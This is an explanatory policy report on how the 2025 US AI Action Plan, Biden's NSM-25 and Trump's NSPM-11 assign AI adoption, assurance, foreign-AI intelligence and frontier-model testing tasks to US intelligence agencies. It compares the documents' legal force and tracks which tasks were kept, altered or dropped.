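# US intelligence agencies under the 2025 AI Action Plan: adopting AI and assessing frontier models

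## Which agencies and policy documents are involved?

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Much of the plan is about industry, including lighter regulation, more data centres and tighter controls on chip exports. A smaller part recommends that US intelligence agencies compare American adoption of AI with that of rivals, collect intelligence on foreign AI projects, help set standards for relying on AI systems, and help evaluate the security risks of the most capable models. President Biden had already ordered overlapping work in his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25. President Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

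### The Intelligence Community and its director

The Intelligence Community (IC) consists of the 18 government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence for the United States. Two of them, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), are independent. The other 16 sit inside six departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing from the research arm of Congress. These agencies differ a good deal. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies military intelligence to forces worldwide, has more than 16,500 employees, according to ODNI's *Members of the IC*. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research consists of foreign-affairs analysts who write for the Secretary of State.

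The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) leads the IC. Congress created the post in 2004, on the advice of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2025), one official had run the CIA, advised the president and managed all the other agencies. The commission wanted a director who did not also run the CIA. Under the U.S. Code's section *Director of National Intelligence*, the DNI is the president's principal adviser on intelligence and may not also head the CIA or any other part of the IC. As a result, the DNI has few staff of their own. The CIA's director reports to the DNI but runs the CIA, and nearly everyone else in the IC works for a department with its own secretary.

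Under the U.S. Code, the DNI sets priorities for the whole IC, approves requirements for collection and analysis, and settles conflicts when agencies compete for shared assets such as satellites. The DNI also draws up the National Intelligence Program, a single budget that pays for ODNI, the CIA and the strategic-level work of the other agencies. The request for fiscal year 2026 was $81.9 billion. A separate Military Intelligence Program, at $33.6 billion, covers tactical intelligence for the armed forces. The DNI helps draft that budget but does not make the final decision.

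The president can, however, override the DNI's tasking decisions. To move money between programmes during the year, the DNI needs the approval of the White House budget office and must show that the new use has a higher priority. In any one year, the DNI must take less than $150 million in total from a department or agency, and less than 5 percent of its funds under the National Intelligence Program, unless the head of that department (or of the CIA) agrees to more. Within these limits, the DNI could rescue a struggling AI project but could not rebuild a large agency around AI against its leaders' wishes.

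Congress further narrowed the DNI's role in December 2025. It removed the DNI's power to transfer staff between agencies and the clause that let the DNI set up new intelligence centres at will, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*. The DNI now has fewer ways to bring the IC's scarce AI specialists together in one place.

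ODNI has also shrunk. In August 2025 it announced a reorganisation that was to cut its staff by over 40 percent by the end of that fiscal year and close units including its centre for intelligence on cyber threats. On 28 July 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30 percent staff reduction, as DiMolfetta reported in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026). Later that day the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as DNI on a party-line vote, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as Trump's next intelligence chief* (2026). By November Clayton was asking some of the dismissed employees to come back, according to an NBC News account quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). ODNI has to coordinate AI work across all 18 organisations, so its headcount directly affects how much coordination it can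 do.

### Why the Defense Department matters

Nine of the 18 organisations belong to the Defense Department (DOD). Five are the intelligence arms of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. The other four are large agencies that serve the whole government:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and decodes foreign communications, and protects the government's own.
- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) turns satellite pictures and mapping data into intelligence.
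- The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and runs the spy satellites.
- The DIA studies foreign armed forces.

Each of these four agencies in effect answers to both the Secretary of Defense and the DNI. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Defense pertaining to National Intelligence Program* makes the Secretary responsible for running them and for ensuring that they carry out the DNI's policies and resource decisions and meet the needs of military commanders. Those demands can conflict, for instance when a commander and a White House adviser both want the same analysts. The Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security also serves as the DNI's adviser on defence intelligence and reports to both the Secretary and the DNI.

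For AI the upshot is that the DNI can accomplish rather little without the Pentagon. Most of the machinery for gathering signals and imagery is there, and so are the data that an AI system would work on. NSPM-11 reflects this: the White House assigned six separate tasks to the DNI and the Secretary of Defense together. (The memorandum calls the latter the Secretary of War, because since September 2025 the department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title.)

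### From a question to an answer

Intelligence officers describe their work as a cycle. Suppose a presidential adviser wants to know whether a foreign company is about to train a much larger AI model. The DNI's priorities determine how much effort the question gets. In the collection stage, a satellite photographs a data centre under construction, the NSA intercepts messages about chip deliveries, and a CIA officer hears from a source inside the company. Processing then makes this material usable. Linguists translate the messages, and imagery specialists measure the buildings and count the cooling units. Analysts weigh the evidence, which may conflict, and write a judgement that includes how confident they are in it. The report goes to the adviser, who may or may not make a decision based on it and usually comes back with another question.

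A language model could be used at any of these stages. It is easiest to use in processing, where it can transcribe, translate and summarise far more text than human linguists can read. In analysis it could search old reports, draft a paragraph or look for flaws in a colleague's argument, and at the end it could shorten a long assessment for a busy reader. The consequences of an error vary with the stage. An officer who doubts a translation can check the original message, but a mistaken inference in a fluent draft is harder to find because there is no single original to check it against. In NSM-25, Biden told the agencies to review their procedures for "threats to analytic integrity" from AI tools, and listed users' tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output as one of the risks.

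### Four terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time. NSM-25 defines the term roughly this way, with performance judged by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. The definition sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so a model stops qualifying once newer ones overtake it, and any list of frontier models goes out of date within months. NSPM-11 also uses the term but doesn't define it.

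A *national security system* is a government computer system for intelligence, military or classified work. These systems have separate security rules from other federal systems. An interagency body, the Committee on National Security Systems, writes policy for them, and the director of the NSA oversees their security as National Manager. The NSA therefore influences how other agencies secure AI in these systems, in addition to using AI itself.

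A *classified network* carries information at a set level of secrecy, such as secret or top secret, and has no open connection to the public internet. All classified networks are national security systems, but other systems can be too, such as the computer in a weapon. An analyst on a classified network cannot open a commercial chatbot in a browser, so somebody has to install a copy of the model on approved machines inside the network and keep replacing it as better versions come out.

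*AI assurance* means the testing and evidence that justify relying on an AI system for a given use. Evidence for one use does not automatically apply to another, since a model that translates newspapers reliably may still be bad at detecting whether a source is lying. In NSPM-11, assurance also includes contract terms that would stop a supplier from switching off or altering a system that a mission depends on.

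### Three offices that deal with frontier models

Two of the most important offices for testing frontier models are outside the IC. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models in cooperation with their developers. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, assesses whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Within the IC, the NSA's AI Security Center works on the security of AI systems and on the cyber threats that AI creates.

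Responsibility for testing AI models is divided according to how secret the material is. Biden gave Commerce the lead on voluntary, unclassified testing before a model's release, and left nuclear risk to the Energy Department and classified cyber testing to the NSA. A realistic nuclear test requires weapons-design information that most Commerce staff and most AI companies are not allowed to see.

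### The documents and their legal force

Four documents make up the main sequence. A statute and a further executive order belong beside them.

| Date | Document | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2024 | NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on AI and national security | Directed agencies until 5 June 2026 |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179, the first order on AI policy of Trump's second term | Directed White House advisers to write an action plan |
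| 23 July 2025 | The Action Plan | Recommends; binds nobody |
| 18 December 2025 | Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 | Statute; binds the executive branch, including the president |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on advanced AI innovation and security | Directs agencies; voluntary for companies |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum on AI and national security | Directs agencies |

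The Action Plan has the least legal force of these documents. The White House calls it a "roadmap", and its proposals are recommended actions that an agency can ignore without breaking any rule. A recommendation gains force when it is included in a binding document, such as a presidential order, a budget or an act of Congress.

Executive orders and presidential memoranda are both instructions from the president to executive branch officials, and they carry much the same weight. The main practical difference is that executive orders appear in the government's official gazette, while a memorandum may stay partly or wholly secret. The public cannot read all of the agencies' instructions, because NSM-25 had a classified annex and one was due for NSPM-11 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026.

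In NSPM-11, the president sets deadlines of 90 or 120 days for most tasks. If an agency misses one, the White House can complain and Congress can ask questions or withhold funds. Citizens and companies cannot sue over it, because both memoranda state that they create no right enforceable against the government in court. Both also apply only as far as existing law and available money allow.

A president can also cancel such an order at any time, as Trump did with NSM-25. Biden had issued that memorandum to fulfil part of an earlier executive order on AI. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, but NSM-25 stayed in force for another sixteen months. For more than ten of those months, Biden's memorandum still bound the agencies alongside Trump's non-binding plan. NSPM-11 then rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which included the rules officials had written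 under it.

On 2 June, three days before signing NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The order covers companies' own models, whereas NSPM-11 is chiefly about what the government buys, builds and protects.

The Intelligence Authorization Act passed as one division of Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Its sections on AI include a ban on using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on IC systems. Because the ban is in a statute, a memorandum cannot repeal it. Another section, reproduced in the U.S. Code, requires ODNI and five agencies (the CIA, NSA, NGA, NRO and DIA) each to measure how well it is adopting new technology and to brief congressional committees on the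 results by 18 December 2026. The Action Plan has no comparable mechanism for making agencies report.

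## What does the 2025 plan ask intelligence agencies to do?

The Action Plan names the IC or ODNI in nine recommendations. Three more, all about testing AI models, involve "national security agencies" or agencies with relevant expertise, and some intelligence agencies fit both descriptions. These twelve are a small share of the plan's 103 recommendations, as counted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). About 19 recommendations cite DOD, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'*.

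| Task | Lead | Role of the IC or ODNI | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare AI adoption by the United States, its competitors and its adversaries | DOD | ODNI coordinates with DOD; the IC adapts its own AI programmes to the results | 5–6 |
| Collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | None named | The IC is one of five collaborators | 6 |
| Help American AI developers protect their work | DOD, Homeland Security, CAISI and "other appropriate members of the IC" | Shares the lead | 12 |
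| Create technical standards for high-security AI data centres | DOD, the IC, the National Security Council and Commerce's standards institute | Shares the lead | 16 |
| Refine DOD's Responsible AI and Generative AI toolkits | DOD | ODNI collaborates | 18 |
| Publish an IC Standard on AI Assurance | ODNI | Leads alone, consulting DOD and CAISI | 18 |
| Encourage sharing of information on AI vulnerabilities | DOD, Homeland Security and ODNI | Shares the lead | 19 |
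| Enforce chip export controls worldwide | Commerce | IC officials collaborate | 21 |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | None named | The IC is one of the employers | 22 |
| Test frontier models for national security risks | CAISI | Not named; agencies with weapons or cyber expertise collaborate | 22 |
| Test adversaries' AI systems for security flaws and foreign influence | CAISI | Not named; "national security agencies" collaborate | 22 |
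| Build and update national security tests for AI | None named | Not named; "national security agencies" collaborate | 22–23 |

### Who leads

ODNI is solely responsible for one task, the assurance standard. It shares the lead on vulnerability information with DOD and the Department of Homeland Security, and the IC as a whole shares the lead on data-centre standards. For most of the other tasks, intelligence agencies play a supporting role. They help DOD compare AI adoption, Commerce enforce the chip controls, and CAISI test frontier models.

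The plan names no lead agency for the work on foreign frontier projects. It recommends doing the work "via collaboration" between the IC, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The IC would presumably do most of it, since it is the only one of the five whose main business is collecting secret intelligence. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a law firm's summary arranged by agency, lists the task under Commerce with CAISI in charge. It also lists a version of the task under OSTP, without the IC, but the plan's text supports neither assignment.

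Counts of ODNI's tasks vary for a similar reason. Curl used a language model to tag the plan's actions by agency, checked the tags by hand, and counted five for ODNI. One of those, a revision of the government's playbooks for cyber incidents, does not mention ODNI in the plan's text, which leaves four.

The plan assigns the lead in protecting AI developers to DOD, Homeland Security, CAISI "and other appropriate members of the IC". This wording is odd because CAISI is not part of the IC, and only some parts of the two departments are. A company with a suspected spy on its staff could not tell from this passage whether the NSA, the FBI or another agency would contact it.

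The case for involving intelligence agencies is fairly strong. Janet Egan argued in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that companies alone lack the threat intelligence to defend themselves against sophisticated states. Egan wanted data-centre operators to get help too, and thought the government might eventually need to impose security requirements. Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked for faster declassification of relevant intelligence and for clear roles for the NSA and for CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. Covino also pointed to the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill that would direct the NSA to write a strategy for securing the industry.

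### What the verbs imply

The verbs in the twelve recommendations vary in how much they demand. "Publish" is the strictest, because ODNI either has issued an assurance standard or hasn't, although outsiders would not know if it issued one on a classified network. The standard would come under Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's policy on AI. Commentators said little about it in 2025. R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists it among cybersecurity measures without further comment, and CNAS left the passage out of its annotated text.

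The plan's verb for the data-centre standards, "create", is nearly as firm. The White House wants these buildings to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Bill Anderson-Samways of IAPS thought this would take new research on securing hardware and supply chains, as well as vetting and monitoring of contractors' staff. Anderson-Samways also wanted contractors to train and fine-tune models for military and intelligence use inside the secure centres, since an attacker who tampers with a model during training does not need to break in later.

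At the other end are "collaborate" and "encourage". A few meetings would satisfy the first, and a memo might satisfy the second.

Two of the plan's phrases imply earlier work. DOD is to "continue to refine" its existing Responsible AI toolkits. Breaking Defense reported that Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, ordered the department to follow a set of ethical principles for AI, and that officials under Biden turned them into detailed online checklists for people running AI programmes. Trump cancelled many of Biden's AI directives but kept the checklists. DOD is also to "regularly update" the joint assessments of AI adoption, which suggests that a first edition already existed, but the White House cites none.

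The plan is also unclear about what those assessments should compare. It refers to adoption "by the United States, its competitors, and its adversaries' national security establishments". The phrase "national security establishments" may apply to all three parties or only to the adversaries. If it applies to all three, DOD would compare armies and spy agencies with their foreign counterparts, but if it applies only to the adversaries, DOD might compare adoption across the whole American economy with adoption by the Chinese military. The surrounding section doesn't resolve this, since it is mostly about slow adoption in industries such as healthcare. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS took the comparison to include armed forces, intelligence agencies and the scientific enterprise.

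The plan asks agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. These steps follow the intelligence cycle but leave out analysis. Prioritizing and distributing may matter more than collecting. Oliver Guest of IAPS recalled that the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to catch many policymakers off guard, even though some open sources had discussed its importance months before. If Guest is right, the problem in that case was attention and distribution, and more secret collection would not have fixed it.

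These tasks overlap considerably. DOD compares adoption, the five collaborators follow foreign projects, and CAISI's tests of adversaries' systems should cover "the state of international AI competition" and the adoption of foreign AI. The White House does not say who reconciles the results if they conflict. Chilukuri said that the IC currently tends to look abroad while Commerce looks at home, and that their analyses are rarely combined. Giving them shared tasks might help, but nobody has the job of merging their work.

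### Chips, model tests and researchers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls on advanced AI chips. Smugglers evade these controls by shipping chips through third countries. The plan recommends that Commerce work with intelligence officials to find out where this is happening, then increase end-use checks there, particularly in countries where the bureau has no officer. An end-use check establishes whether the chips are still with the declared buyer.

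Analysts liked this idea. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a recap from a Georgetown University research centre, says that help from the IC could make up for the bureau's "notoriously slim budget" without an act of Congress. But Onni Aarne of IAPS wrote that better information about smuggling is useful only if the bureau has enough staff to act on it, which would require Congress to approve the president's request for more funding. The law firm Steptoe (2025) noted that it was unclear how Commerce would use information from the IC against the targets of enforcement cases. A company facing penalties will want to see the evidence, but the agency that supplied it will want to protect its source.

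The recommendations on testing frontier models rest on an argument about foreign intelligence. The White House reasons that because American models lead, the dangers they pose are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. On this reasoning, a cyber test of an American model is also a forecast of what a Chinese one may do later. The forecast depends on American models being ahead and on rivals developing similar abilities in a similar order.

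Such work needs people who understand the models, and the White House recommends that the IC and other agencies prioritize hiring leading AI researchers. However, the plan offers agencies no new pay or hiring powers. Michael Depp of CNAS expected private firms to outbid the government for top talent in most cases. Cara Labrador of IAPS wanted the IC to take stock of its AI skills, as the White House had recommended for DOD. She also suggested a reserve of outside experts who already hold security clearances, because waiting months for clearance would take too long in a crisis. ODNI, however, was soon planning to cut staff.

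### Sharing information about AI vulnerabilities

An AI vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make an AI system misbehave or leak information. Some are ordinary bugs in the software around a model, while others are specific to AI, such as doctored examples in the training data or inputs that make a model reveal private data. If one agency discovers such a flaw, other agencies that run the same model probably have it too, so a quick warning is useful.

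This is the only one of the twelve recommendations for which the White House cites a presidential order. In Executive Order 14306, which the Federal Register (2025) published in June 2025, Trump gave the DNI and the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security until 1 November 2025 to bring AI flaws and break-ins into the processes they already used for other software. They were to track, respond to and report incidents, and to share "indicators of compromise", the traces an intruder leaves, such as the address of a server that malicious code contacts. The Action Plan, less than seven weeks later, has the same three offices lead the task but asks them only to "encourage the responsible sharing" of information, whereas the order said they "shall incorporate" AI flaws into their procedures.

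The order's main provisions, apart from a subsection on encryption that can resist quantum computers, do not apply to national security systems, which include the IC's own. Read literally, the order gave the DNI a deadline for handling AI flaws better, but that duty did not extend to the networks on which analysts do their classified work. Separate rules could cover those networks.

"Responsible" is also open to interpretation. An agency that finds a flaw in a model popular with a foreign government could warn the developer, or it could keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. The White House gives no guidance on that choice. Under a related recommendation, agencies would share known AI flaws with private companies only "as appropriate".

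Morgan Peirce of CNAS called the plan's measures on incident response, including this one, "welcome but insufficient". Peirce objected that public-private work on cyber threats already consists largely of exchanging information, and argued that the government and companies would do better to write joint playbooks and rehearse for AI incidents.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a different mechanism. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, who take part voluntarily (Federal Register, 2026). The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and decides which to repair first. The Treasury had to consult the Defense Department through the director of the NSA. The order does not list the DNI, who shared the lead in the Action Plan, among the officials to be consulted.

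### Does the plan speed up AI in intelligence analysis?

The plan's text only weakly supports reading it as a push to give intelligence analysts access to AI.

DOD has its own section in the plan, with five recommendations for adopting AI. They cover training staff, a "virtual proving ground" for AI and autonomous systems, automating routine workflows, priority access to commercial computing power in an emergency, and AI teaching at military colleges. The headings listed on the White House web page for the plan include nothing similar for the IC. Early coverage also emphasised DOD, as in DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025). Half of the IC's organisations are inside DOD, so the section applies to some intelligence work. For example, the NGA could put part of its imagery processing on DOD's list of workflows to automate, but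 the CIA, which is outside DOD, has no such list.

The remaining pressure to adopt AI is indirect. One source is the adoption comparison, which DOD and the IC are supposed to use to adjust their AI programmes. American agencies would have a reason to hurry if it showed that Chinese intelligence was ahead, but they might change nothing if it showed the reverse.

Another is the recommendation to "mandate that all Federal agencies" give employees access to frontier language models, with training, wherever their work could benefit. Read literally, "all Federal agencies" includes the CIA and the rest of the IC, and the White House makes no exception for them. But someone still has to issue the mandate, and the surrounding recommendations depend on government-wide offices such as the White House budget office and the General Services Administration, which handles much civilian purchasing. The duty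 also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives agencies a lot of leeway on classified networks, where installing any new model takes work. An agency could also comply by giving staff a chatbot for unclassified emails. The wording therefore seems to cover the IC without guaranteeing analysts a model for classified work.

The statement closest to the popular reading is on page 16, where the White House writes that AI systems are "particularly well-suited to processing raw intelligence data today". It uses this to argue that data centres must be secure against attack, because agencies will probably use AI on very sensitive material. This is a prediction, and it concerns processing rather than analysis. The accompanying recommendation to "advance agency adoption of classified compute environments" names no agency, but it would help analysts in practice, since they need somewhere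 to run a model.

The White House is more cautious on page 9 of the plan, where it warns that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in national security. By contrast, the aim of NSPM-11 in June 2026 was to put the best AI systems "into the hands of America's warfighters and intelligence professionals", as quoted in FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

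### No deadlines, money or reports

None of the twelve recommendations has a deadline of its own, a budget or a reporting requirement. The closest thing to a timetable came from OSTP director Michael Kratsios, who, according to Akin, expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months. That would have meant between January and July 2026.

Analysts noticed the gap at once. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the sections on testing frontier models and securing AI companies but wrote that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked whether the administration could spread AI quickly through government "without new funding". Jenny Marron of IAPS noted that the three executive orders Trump signed with the plan, on data-centre permits, AI exports and ideological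 bias in models, did not cover its security recommendations. She doubted that agencies with shrinking budgets and staff would act on those recommendations without a further push.

Congress asked about progress in January 2026. One question in the House Science Committee's briefing paper (2026) for a hearing on the plan was how OSTP was coordinating with other agencies. Kratsios testified that the White House was coordinating the work across government. He summarized the plan as three priorities, none of which was intelligence: energy, exports of American technology, and removing barriers to innovation. The Wilson Center has since suggested that Congress require regular public reports on all 103 recommendations, though secrecy would limit such reports on the intelligence items.

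The further push that Marron wanted came only in June 2026, with the executive order on advanced AI and NSPM-11.

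## Which intelligence tasks from the 2024 memorandum survived?

None of the main intelligence tasks in NSM-25 survived unchanged. Trump altered four, including the NSA's classified tests of AI models and the effort to buy AI faster. Five others have no counterpart in the public text of NSPM-11, including the coordination group that ODNI and DOD were to co-chair. The fate of the rest depends on classified documents.

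### NSM-25 under a new president

Biden signed NSM-25 twelve days before the 2024 election, and most of its deadlines fell after he left office. Only two of the intelligence tasks discussed here were due before then. DOD and ODNI had until 23 November 2024 to set up a working group on buying AI, and the chief AI officers of eleven departments and agencies had until 8 December to form the coordination group.

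Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, left open whether Trump would rescind, replace or keep the memorandum. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 required tasks and tried to predict which would last. Shaw expected the provisions on bias and discrimination to go first, and thought work on foreign threats and AI recruitment would probably continue. But Shaw warned that Trump might find it easier to repeal the whole document and replace parts of it as needed, which is roughly what happened.

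Shaw noted that a president can also tell agencies informally to stop carrying out a memorandum, long before any formal repeal. So even though NSM-25 remained in force, agencies may not have been following it.

Parts of the memorandum no longer made sense because they relied on Biden policies that the Trump administration had revoked or replaced. Biden had taken the memorandum's definitions from his 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Biden had also wanted a new talent committee, due on 22 January, to send a representative to a hiring task force set up under that order. In April, OMB, the White House budget office, replaced the civilian AI rules that Biden had wanted the memorandum's risk framework to match.

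The new civilian rules did not apply to DOD or the IC, so NSM-25 was still the main presidential instruction on AI for intelligence agencies. Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, said in Just Security's podcast *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* (2025), recorded that month, that it was too early to tell what the new administration's AI policy for national security agencies would be. He presumed that the administration's review of everything that resulted from the revoked order included NSM-25.

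There is little public evidence of what agencies did with their tasks in the meantime. One task was complete from the start, since Biden's officials published the risk framework alongside the memorandum. There is indirect evidence of the NSA's testing. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide for people considering government jobs, cites reporting that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. This is consistent with Biden's order that the NSA coordinate its cyber testing with CAISI's predecessor, but it doesn't show that the NSA had the tests ready by the deadline of 21 February 2025, or that it built them because of NSM-25. Most of the other products were internal recommendations or reports to the president, which outsiders would not expect to see.

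The first full reports from departments and from ODNI were due on 21 July 2025. The Action Plan, which the White House released two days later, did not mention NSM-25. Under NSM-25, the coordination group was supposed to harmonize AI policy for national security systems, while the plan recommended a different body, the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Council, as the "primary venue" for coordinating AI adoption across government. The plan also recommended that OMB work with all agencies to revise or repeal guidance and memoranda that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. That could have covered guidance that agencies wrote under NSM-25, but OMB had no power to cancel the president's memorandum.

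### NSPM-11 as a whole

NSPM-11 is about six pages long, while NSM-25 is more than twenty. It applies to the "national security enterprise", the White House's term for DOD, the IC and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. It begins with four principles, and the tasks follow from them.

*Adoption* means finding missions where AI would help, removing obstacles, and giving staff the most advanced models without delay. *Adaptation* means starting from commercial or open-source AI and building in-house only where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. *Assurance* covers testing and the contract terms that stop suppliers from disabling or altering a system. *Accountability* means that commanders and agency heads are answerable for lawful use, and that AI may not be used for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

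The assurance principle depends on four defined properties. A system is reliable if it performs as required under given conditions, and robust if it keeps performing when conditions change. For example, a model that translates intercepted messages might be reliable on formal Mandarin but not robust if it fails on slang. Steerability is the ability to shape the model's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor what it does and correct it. NSM-25 had no such list of definitions and used the more general phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.

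Observers linked the timing of the new memorandum to a contract dispute. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let DOD use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and DOD declared the company a supply-chain risk. Jack Shanahan, founder of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said there was "absolutely no question" that the memorandum came from that dispute, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. If he is right, the dispute did more to end NSM-25 than the policy review that began in January 2025.

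NSPM-11 repealed NSM-25 in June 2026, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 12 June, about a later memorandum on the cybersecurity of national security systems, misdates the signing of NSPM-11 to June 2025. A reader who relied on it would wrongly conclude that NSM-25 had already been repealed when the Action Plan came out.

### The tasks compared

The table tracks ten tasks from NSM-25, along with its classified annex, through the two later documents. "Dropped by name" means the public text of NSPM-11 has no counterpart to the task or body, though an agency may still do similar work under its own authority.

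| NSM-25 task and due date | Action Plan, July 2025 | NSPM-11, June 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review intelligence priorities for threats to American AI (22 January 2025) | Prioritize intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | DNI prioritizes collection and analysis on foreign AI | Altered |
| List weak points in the AI supply chain (22 April 2025) | No such task for the IC | No public counterpart | Unknowable |
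| Build classified NSA tests of models' cyber abilities (21 February 2025) | CAISI leads tests; agencies with cyber expertise help | Not repeated, but the executive order of 2 June gives the NSA a similar role | Altered |
| Form a procurement working group (23 November 2024) | Government-wide purchasing toolbox | Agencies update their own procurement processes | Altered |
| Review threats to analytic integrity (no date) | None | None | Dropped by name |
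| Study joint AI development with allies (23 March 2025) | Export American AI to allies | Share findings about foreign AI with allies | Dropped by name |
| Follow a risk framework (published with NSM-25) | IC assurance standard | New governance policy | Altered |
| Form a coordination group (8 December 2024) | Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Council | None | Dropped by name |
| Form a talent committee (22 January 2025) | Recruit leading AI researchers | Special hiring powers and a talent reserve | Dropped by name |
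| Report to the president every year (from 21 July 2025) | None | None | Dropped by name |
| Carry out a classified annex | None | New classified annex | Unknowable |

The research instruction came closest to being kept, although it is not in the table. Biden told ODNI, the NSA, the NGA and five other organisations to prioritize research on making AI systems more secure, robust and reliable. NSPM-11 has much the same instruction for agencies in general.

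The two memoranda use similar language on intelligence priorities but set different targets. Biden's memorandum focused on who was trying to steal or sabotage American AI, including the chip industry behind it. NSPM-11 has the DNI cover foreign AI itself, from chips and models to the laws that govern them, wherever these threaten American security or competitiveness. An officer who looked for foreign spies approaching engineers at an American laboratory would now also study how good a foreign laboratory's models are. Protective work continues under NSPM-11, which separately orders partnerships to help American companies secure their technology, but the White House no longer publicly asks for a review of whether intelligence priorities cover that work.

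The DNI's new instruction also has no deadline. Biden's review was a single task with a due date, whereas an instruction to "prioritize" is open-ended, and a DNI could claim to be following it at almost any level of effort.

**The supply chain.** ODNI was supposed to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt them. Shaw had expected Trump to build on this. In NSPM-11, the White House promises a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict", but most of the specific measures concern American vendors that might withdraw a product. A list of ways to disrupt the supply of AI chips would help an attacker, so it would be an obvious candidate for a classified annex. ODNI may therefore still be updating its list, or it may have stopped in June 2026.

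NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" at some length, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, or the annex may use the term.

Biden's 2024 memorandum ordered fast, repeatable classified tests of how much a misused AI model could speed up cyberattacks. Trump kept the NSA in this work but moved it to the executive order of 2 June. Under that order, the NSA helps develop a classified benchmark, and its director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Horizon. Developers can then choose to share those models with the government before release. The NSA's results used to serve as advice for officials and developers, and they now also determine which models the voluntary scheme covers.

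Horizon also points out that NSPM-11 does not mention the Commerce Department, which had been at the centre of Biden's arrangements for testing.

**Buying AI.** Under NSM-25, the working group had until 22 May 2025 to write recommendations for the council that maintains the government's purchasing regulations, and the council would then consider whether to propose amendments. In NSPM-11, Trump bypassed both and required DOD, the DNI and the heads of agencies with intelligence units to each revise their own procedures so that they can quickly bring in the latest models from several vendors. This should be faster, but the new procurement task omits Biden's requests for shared use of AI across agencies and for objective measures of safety in purchasing.

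**Analytic integrity.** NSPM-11 contains no equivalent of Biden's order to review procedures for threats to analytic integrity and other problems with AI, such as inaccurate outputs. A general duty to keep policies consistent with the memorandum could cover these problems, but an agency could meet that duty without considering how a chatbot affects an analyst's reasoning. The IC's ordinary standards for sourcing and argument did not lapse with NSM-25 because they do not derive from it.

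Biden also wanted the agencies to consider whether AI could recover secrets from redacted or anonymized documents, which affects what they can safely declassify. That task is gone too, and NSPM-11 doesn't mention the problem.

Under the 2024 memorandum, DOD, the State Department and ODNI were to study whether the United States could develop and use AI jointly with selected allies. The study was to cover possible partner countries and ways to test shared systems at the right level of secrecy. NSPM-11 instead requires the State Department to write a strategy for engaging allies on threats from foreign AI and for sharing the DNI's findings with them "as appropriate".

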